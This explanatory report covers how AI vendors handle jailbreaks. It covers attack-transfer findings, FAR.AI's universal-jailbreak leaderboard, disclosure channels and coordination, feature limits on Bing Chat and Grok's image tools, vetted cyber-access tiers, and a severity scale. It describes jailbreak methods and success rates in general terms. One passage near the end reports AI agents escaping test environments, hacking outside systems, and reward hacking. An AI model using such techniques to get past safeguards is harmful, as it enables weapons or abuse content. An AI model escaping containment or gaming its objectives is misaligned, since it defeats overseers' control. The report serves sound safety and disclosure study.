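Most of the comparisons in the table are between different models, and a new model comes with new training, new filters and sometimes a new policy on what to answer. The table therefore can't reliably show which vendors fixed the jailbreak. For example, Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records. Moonshot may have trained it on this attack, or K3 may be better at recognising jailbreaks of all kinds.

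Models' growing capability does not fully explain their gains in safety. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported a weak correlation between how capable models are and how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097) and, in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributed the gains to engineering investment. These companies therefore probably worked on their safeguards, though not necessarily on this attack.

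Grok 4 is the best candidate for a real patch because it seems to have changed while already in service. Between September and November 2025, it was among the models Barton-Cooper could jailbreak most reliably. In the later test, the same model complied with only 11.2% of requests. The jailbreak still got every request past Grok's outer filter, which blocked 30–41% of the same requests when he sent them without the jailbreak. The refusals came from the model itself, and its visible reasoning often mentioned a biology risk flag just before it refused. This looks more like a new safeguard for biology than a response to one prompt, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed either.

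The test also used only one version of the jailbreak, so its results don't show whether a patch was narrow or broad. To find out, a tester would have to run the original prompt, fresh variants and some unrelated attacks on the same model before and after the change. If the unrelated attacks came to succeed as rarely as the original prompt and its variants, the vendor had probably strengthened its safeguards in general.

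Nobody has published such a test for this jailbreak, but a separate comparison shows that a low rate can be misleading. Barton-Cooper got one partly complete harmful answer from Grok 4.5 in two runs of 179 requests. That same summer, other researchers found Grok 4.5 the easiest of four flagship models to jailbreak.

### Four flagship models under the same attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They collected 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, none designed for a particular model. A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500.

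Running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests per subject, and those that passed that stage were tested on the full set of 72. The researchers called an attack universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

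They also estimated the cost for an attacker with their tools to find one universal jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower bound for the two strongest models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
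| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert needed no special insight into Grok. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on it, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The cost figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

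Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks despite the zeros. There are more than $10^8$ ways to combine the 67 techniques. If a share $p$ of them worked, the chance that 1,000 random picks would all fail would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. At that share, some 300,000 combinations would work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider especially effective against well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more access and more freedom in its methods, had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch.

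On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the automatic grading missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless outcomes. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, which is relevant when an OpenAI model does well.

A comparison with Grok 4.3 supports the idea that SpaceXAI had worked on its defenses in biology. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, so any deliberate improvement did not extend to them.

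Rankings also depend on the attacks used. 0DIN, a company that scans models for known exploits, publishes a live table called *LLM Rankings*. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most vulnerable model, with 492 of 1,385 probes successful, and Grok 4.20 was a close second. GPT-5.4 is older than the OpenAI models FAR.AI tested, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a customer who looked at only one could misjudge which vendor to trust.

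FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the weakest model available. This is convincing for requests that any leading model can answer, but less so when one model is far more capable than the rest, because an attacker who switches then gets worse help. The comparison did not measure how much help each jailbroken model gives, so it can't show how much worse that help would be.

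### Attacks carry over more easily than patches

Researchers have known for years that the same attack can work across different vendors' models. Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an automated method for generating attack text that worked on both open and closed models. He tried one of the published examples on ChatGPT, and it worked. The method's developers doubted that vendors could ever fully patch the weakness.

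Whether a jailbreak will transfer from one model to another is partly predictable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) found that transfer was more likely when the jailbreak worked better on the first model and when the two models' internal representations were more similar. A vendor that learns an attack almost always succeeds on its own model therefore has some reason to warn others, even before anyone has tried it on theirs.

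A fix for one vendor's model may not work as well on another's. Barton-Cooper removed the six components of his prompt one at a time and repeated the test on some of the models. Without the most important component, the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of the requests. Five of the six components affected the success rate on at least one model, but which ones had an effect varied between models. Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the effect. Even so, a filter aimed at the most important component for one vendor's model could stop the attack there and leave it working on another's.

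The FAR.AI results show the same unevenness. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every subject, while others raised it on one model and did little on the other. A vendor can use a competitor's report to build a patch, but has to find out which parts of the attack work on its own model.

### Who could be told, and who answered

Barton-Cooper began contacting developers in September 2025, using official channels where they existed and personal contacts where they did not. He found that some developers' terms overlapped and conflicted. Some developers fixed the vulnerability, while others released new flagship models that still had it.

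Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that SpaceXAI's bounty programme excludes problems with model output and refers people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Grok later became much more resistant to the jailbreak, so somebody may have read the email, but he had no way of knowing.

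According to the same paper, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both use bounty programmes that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades their findings against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

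When an attack works on several vendors' models, such terms may bar a researcher who reports it to one vendor from warning the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, but a researcher without a lawyer is likely to read the terms cautiously and say nothing. Researchers could avoid the conflict by telling every vendor before signing anything, but some vendors have nowhere to send a report.

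Anthropic set up a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company was more open here because it was under pressure from the government's action against Fable 5. Another reason to treat biology more strictly may be that nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once they are public, while people can still fix a software flaw. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret, but it is a poor reason to keep the attack from another vendor.

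Established organisations do somewhat better. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reports that companies listen to his staff but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* credits FAR.AI's testing of GPT-5 and its disclosure of a persuasion benchmark with fixes at OpenAI and Google.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

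Google runs one of the largest reward programmes for AI flaws but excludes jailbreaks from it. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google intends the programme for security vulnerabilities and abuse issues, such as attacks that alter a victim's account or leak private data. It still encourages people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products and to include the model, the context and other metadata.

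Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports them for known attack families. Google's argument is stronger if it means making the model resistant to attacks that nobody has found yet, but the purpose of a reporting programme is to deal with known attacks.

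An older exclusion is easier to justify. Google's (2023) criteria for bug hunters ruled out reports of using an AI product for something harmful that other tools already allow, including getting an answer that is already online. This tests whether the product adds to what a user can do, and it would spare Google's staff from reading thousands of screenshots of rude or trivial output. It would not exclude a universal jailbreak that gives detailed help with a nerve agent.

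Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options inside Google's product. A user can mark a response as unsafe or fill in a form claiming that it is illegal, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither option has a place to explain the method, and Google doesn't promise a reply to either. A complaint about one response can help Google correct that response, but a universal jailbreak can produce any number of unsafe responses, so the reporter needs a way to describe the method to somebody who can test it.

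Companies may also have a legal reason for staying quiet. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people who sue the developer for negligence. Leaving an emailed report unanswered creates less of a record than confirming it. No one has shown that this is why SpaceXAI or any other company stayed silent.

### Earlier warnings between vendors

Anthropic told other developers about many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts, before it published the technique in April 2024. Microsoft told other AI providers about Skeleton Key, which had worked on several companies' models, before publishing its account that June. Both companies were large developers that knew whom to contact and could share their own discoveries without asking permission, advantages that an outside researcher usually lacks.

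Outsiders have sometimes reported jailbreaks through the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. Its notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two attacks that worked on many services with almost identical wording. The first affected eight vendors and the second seven. The centre rated both as low in severity on their own, but treated their wide reach as a sign of a systemic weakness.

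Five companies got the warning on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, then listed as Grok's vendor, on April 8. The centre published on April 25, so the first five had 50 days to prepare and X had 17. A vendor with an automated system like Sangfor's could build a filter in either period if someone passed the warning to the right team.

The notice reports that various vendors had made statements and altered their services, but its list of responses contains a statement from only one of the seven companies notified. That company, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by the first attack, even though its description names DeepSeek among the affected services. The other six are listed as "unknown", so a user of those services could not tell from the notice which ones were still vulnerable.

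### Copies that no patch reaches

All these channels depend on the vendor being able to change the model people are using. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can quickly add a classifier. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick complied with almost every request in Barton-Cooper's test, and downloaded copies will keep doing so whatever their developers learn from the test.

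Jailbreaking has become ordinary enough to be part of FAR.AI's own methods. Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of harmful requests for their tests, so they had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro write many of them. They used other open-weight models to rate the requests because commercial models often refused. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

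Newer open-weight models can be harder to jailbreak. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 complied with far fewer requests than DeepSeek's models did, and with none when their reasoning was on. But anyone running a downloaded copy can turn reasoning off. With K3's reasoning off, the jailbreak succeeded about 20% of the time, and an attacker can repeat a failed request as often as the hardware allows. An attacker can also fine-tune a copy to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

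Fine-tuned copies also spread the problem to people who mean no harm. A company may adapt an open-weight model for customer service and never hear about a flaw in the original. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model can be repeated in dozens of products built on the same technology. The original developer often doesn't know which companies have adapted its model. Each company can put a filter in front of its own copy to protect its service against outside attackers, but the filter has no effect on copies that attackers run themselves.

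Old versions of hosted models are easier to deal with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with all 179 requests, but Anthropic later retired it, so nobody can now use the jailbreak on it through Anthropic. Withdrawing a model this way causes little trouble once most customers have moved to a better one. Until then, the old version needs the same patches as the new one, and a vendor that tests only its flagship may not notice that the old version lacks them.

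### What would help a warning travel

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the most direct current remedy, because its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all of them can patch their own hosted models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to exchange data on jailbreaks routinely, including collections of attacks for training classifiers. The members do not publish how often they use the agreement. The agreement does not help vendors outside the Forum, or a researcher who finds a jailbreak but has no contact at a member company.

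FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released on July 1, 2026, approaches flaw reporting from the researcher's side. Before its release, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for common reporting standards and protection for people who file reports. Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that their colleagues were also discussing a pilot of a Disclosure Coordination Center.

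A reporter answers six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, then chooses who should receive the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimated that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. Organisations could reduce this work by sharing reports with one another, but *FLARE-AI*, the research paper on the tool, found that they rarely do.

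At launch FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff review each one and contact the affected vendors if they think it is warranted. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software. Reporting this way would make it much easier to tell every vendor at once, but it would not give any of them a reason to answer. For the 2025 notice, a well-known coordinator contacted seven companies and had only one statement to publish.

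The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be an independent organisation that checks each jailbreak against a common severity scale and notifies all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Vendors would have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would then release statistics on how long each model took to be fixed. These would be valuable because outsiders currently have to guess from before-and-after comparisons that can't distinguish a patch from a new model.

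A deadline also gives vendors a reason to act, which a private email does not. Deadlines work less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because software users can install an update before the details come out, but a downloaded model may have no update. Publishing the full prompt would help attackers use it on downloaded copies indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals allow for this by letting confidentiality agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or after the deadline. Barton-Cooper treated his own jailbreak in much the same way.

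The clearinghouse would also have to guard working attacks on many companies' models from theft by criminals and foreign governments. It could reduce the risk by sending vendors only a description of the method and a few examples. Vendors would still need enough detail to reproduce the attack on their own systems, and the more vendors receive that detail, the more likely it is to leak before all of them have patched.

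## Limits on features and users: Bing Chat, Grok and vetted cyber access

A developer who has no patch yet can remove something the attack needs, such as long conversations, an image editor or an anonymous account. Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023, and xAI limited Grok's image tools in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have made such a restriction permanent in cybersecurity, applying strict classifiers to the public and looser ones to people who pass a check.

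### Shorter conversations for Bing Chat

In early 2023 Microsoft was trying out a chatbot in its Bing search engine with a preview group. The chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) adds that researchers and journalists had got it to become "emotional" or reveal internal information. Some of them were probably testing its limits on purpose, so the episode was fairly close to a jailbreak, though the results were more embarrassing than dangerous.

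On February 17, Microsoft capped each conversation at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the earlier text cleared. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

The five-turn cap needed no retraining. Microsoft didn't have to know why the model misbehaved, only that it tended to do so late in a conversation. The cap also applied however a request was worded, whereas a classifier trained on examples can't be guaranteed to catch every wording. An attack that moves gradually towards a forbidden subject, like one of the six in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, is hard to complete in five turns. But the cap didn't stop attacks that fit into one message, such as many-shot jailbreaking, and a user could still hold ten full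 conversations a day.

Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure understates how many conversations the cap affected. Fifty messages make about 25 turns, so the 1% excludes conversations of six to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short.

Users objected at once, and within four days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. In a post quoted by TipRanks, it attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back. About a week after the original cap, Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reported, and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it. Users were getting eight turns per conversation within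 a couple of weeks, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* recorded two later increases, to ten turns and then to 15. By raising the cap in small steps, Microsoft could check whether the old behaviour came back before going further.

The same cap on length would hurt users far more today. It would stop attackers from carrying out the long hacking operations that OpenAI most wants to prevent, but it would also stop programming agents, because both routinely work through hundreds of steps.

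### Why Tay went offline instead

Microsoft had responded very differently when an earlier chatbot, Tay, posted offensive tweets. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company unveiled Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016 and that its head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for the tweets by Friday. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", after which the bot, meant for 18- to 24-year-olds on social media, quickly made racist statements and denied the Holocaust. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft deactivated the bot within 24 hours to make "adjustments", then took it off Twitter for the foreseeable future.

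Microsoft could limit Bing Chat because it had linked the failures to conversation length. It had no similar variable to limit with Tay, because the attackers were chatting with the bot in public, as Microsoft had invited everyone to do. Without public chat, little of the product would have been left. Withdrawing Tay stopped the offensive tweets completely, but it also took the bot away from everyone who had been using it harmlessly. That loss was small because Tay was less than a day old. Microsoft would have lost much more by switching off Bing Chat, which was part of a search engine it wanted people to use every day.

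A pause for adjustments became an indefinite withdrawal within two days, whereas Microsoft was already loosening Bing's cap after four days.

### Grok's image tools

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that at the peak in early January, this happened thousands of times an hour in Grok's public replies. One early case dates from December 28, 2025. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reports that xAI said nothing for days, and that the apology that circulated was text Grok had generated at a user's request.

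Much of this misuse needed no jailbreak because users could get the images just by asking. When Reuters journalists later sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined. The main problem was that xAI lacked a safeguard its competitors had, so the case provides little evidence about how a feature restriction holds up against people with a working jailbreak. It is better evidence of how hard it is to restrict a feature everywhere it appears.

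xAI acted in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the January 14 announcement | Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account on X | The same edits, for anyone who paid |
| January 14 | No user could have the Grok account edit real people into revealing clothing; no user on X could generate such images where they are illegal | Generating such images on X where they are legal, and other ways of reaching Grok |
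| After January | People with UK internet addresses could not view, generate or share pornographic images in the standalone Grok service | Users in other countries |

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI limited image creation on X to paying users the week before it introduced the block. DW reported that the charge was meant to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. It may have deterred some people, because a payment is easier to trace than a free account, but it also stopped every free user from creating images on X, including those with harmless requests.

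The January 14 rule restricted harmless users much less because it removed only one kind of image. But enforcing it requires a classifier to recognise that a photograph shows a real person and that the requested clothing is revealing, and people can try to get around a classifier. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't working yet, and TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. Switching off image editing altogether would have restricted harmless users more, but there would have been no classifier to bypass.

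Nine Reuters reporters tested the block, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images — even when told subjects didn’t consent*. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases.

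That is a fall from 82% to 67%, which chance could explain with so few attempts. xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit acts, so the results don't show whether xAI had blocked the most serious images.

Grok's public account on X, however, was no longer producing these images on the same scale. The restriction had worked best where everyone could see the results. It worked much less well in the chatbot, which it did not properly cover and where a user could make the same images in private.

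Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January but could not investigate image creation in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. Ofcom says the company nevertheless agreed at that time to block images of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service too. Reuters reporters, some of them in Britain, were still getting such images from Grok at the end of January. Either the company added the block after those tests, or the block did not catch everything the reporters tried. The later limits on pornography depend on a user's internet address, which people can disguise by connecting through a server abroad.

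Some governments went further than xAI. PBS reported that Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok entirely. A national block doesn't depend on a classifier's accuracy, but it also cuts off people who use Grok for translation or homework. Investigations disrupt users less but take much longer. xAI announced its block on editing 17 days after the December 28 incident, while Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law when CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* covered its update on October 14.

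### Checking who is asking

Limits on conversations and features treat all users alike, or distinguish them only by payment and location. This works badly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, so Anthropic vets users instead. When it expanded Project Glasswing, it acknowledged that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

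If a developer widens a classifier after a jailbreak, security workers get most of the new false positives. If they can get an exemption, the developer can keep a wide safety margin for everyone else. Under an early version of this arrangement, Anthropic always blocked work that is almost always malicious, such as ransomware, but could lift the blocks on dual-use work for approved users. The arrangement covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so approved defenders had no exemption when the July classifier began to flag harmless debugging on Fable 5.

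On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the scheme with Project Glasswing and gave it three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models open to the public "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use them to review code, repair known flaws, look for flaws in their own code and sort security alerts. For most other security work, users may need one of the tiers that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

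| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
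| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and describes its security work. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must also prove that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must show that its testers are qualified and that someone in authority approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

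No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Red Team members are also still blocked from deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported.

Anthropic measured the difference between tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each:

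| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 also completed 34 trials without safeguards, so the 16 failures under Red Team Access probably reflect the model's own limits. The four completed trials under Defense Access are more worrying, because that tier is not meant for attacks and individuals can join it. Nothing in the published results suggests that anyone used a jailbreak in these trials, so the 50 blocks show only how the classifiers treat undisguised requests.

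### Daybreak's two levels

OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement two months earlier. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it acknowledges that the public safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates at all the leading companies.

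The first level of the programme, Daybreak Blue, gives approved users Sol without those system-level safeguards. They can use it to find vulnerabilities, review code, analyse malware, respond to incidents and check patches. The second, Daybreak Red, gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Sol remains available to everyone with the safeguards in place, whereas the limited GPT-5.6 preview in June kept a whole model from the public.

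OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, including the development of chained exploits and ways around authentication:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue hardly changes the result because Sol's training makes it refuse such requests even without the outer safeguards. OpenAI therefore needed a separately trained model for its more permissive tier, while Anthropic can move Opus 5.5 between tiers by changing the classifiers around it. A stolen Blue login is also much less useful to the thief than a stolen Red one. The test leaves out the ordinary defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the 2.0% result does not mean that the tier is useless.

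The increase from 57.3% to 95.0% was a deliberate relaxation after security researchers complained that the earlier specialised model kept refusing them. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose for its announcement, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models could not solve in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI also reported that its researchers used the model to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Outsiders can check this result, and Google has released a fix.

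Anthropic's figures for defensive work are larger and harder to interpret. Project Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. But The Hacker News cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic or the project. Defenders may have fixed most of the others in time, or attackers may never have been interested in most of them.

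### Delays, stolen accounts and unruly agents

A developer can tighten the public classifier in a day, but a defender who has not yet enrolled may wait two weeks or more for Red Team Access. Anthropic grants a lower tier during the review if the applicant qualifies for one. Approved users can still run into refusals for work that their tier allows. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on the number of people, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people.

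Vetting also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who takes over a Red Team account doesn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks, and it retains most members' data to look for misuse. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September 1. Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have some of these protections in place, and a careless company could do so incorrectly.

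Vetting customers does not protect against a model that goes further than they asked. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, and advises Daybreak customers to isolate them from sensitive systems and the open internet. In November it announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the announcement followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked outside systems. OpenAI relaxed access for defenders but said it had also trained the new model to be more cautious about users' intentions and less prone to reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task properly.

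### Does vetting favour large organisations?

On the day Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

The application rules partly support this complaint. A large company probably already has a security certificate and a bug bounty, and can assign somebody to the paperwork. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however good their record. OpenAI opened both Daybreak levels to approved individuals, so vetting does not require Anthropic's exclusion of them. But OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their own security products, an advantage that small competitors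 may struggle to match.

Anthropic's main reply is that most defenders need only Defense Access, which is open to individuals on paid plans. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, lists small security firms as eligible, along with infrastructure operators of any size, such as regional hospitals and municipal utilities. All tiers include Mythos models, so an approved individual can now use a kind of model that returned in June only for selected US organisations. Small testing firms without the usual accreditation have a separate route to Red Team Access, which requires a business at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Many small firms could meet these requirements, but a new firm or a person working alone could not.

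Defenders can also benefit without direct access to a permissive model. Anthropic lets security firms use their access on behalf of clients if the firms' own staff run the model and clients see only the finished results. It approves each service separately and has since begun to accept some defensive products as well. In August it let Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

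Vetted access serves ordinary defensive work fairly well and offensive testing less well. It also leaves the companies to decide who gets access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible for a hacking tool, but they can count against a hospital because of its location as easily as against a small firm. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

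Anthropic (2026) launched a free service in October that regularly scans open-source code with its strongest models and proposes repairs. The service can help volunteers who would never qualify as a red team. They still have to check what it finds, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that the open-source community is already severely short of resources.

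## Choosing a response: severity scales, legal powers and a worked comparison

A developer who has confirmed a jailbreak must decide how much service to take away while staff work on a patch. In 2026 Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum each published a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, already had one. These ratings help a company decide which report to handle first, but they leave out what users lose when a model goes offline, so a high rating is not in itself a reason to withdraw the model.

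### Anthropic's draft scale

At the start of July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) so that developers and governments could discuss a jailbreak in the same terms, which they had failed to do in June. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

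A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces Anthropic's short description of a low and a high score on each axis.

| Axis | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other tools can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many offensive tasks the technique works on | Narrow targets only | Many targets or types of attack |
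| Ease of weaponization: the effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might require a very experienced prompter and still produce an exploit that few hackers could write. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working exploit out of 20 still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

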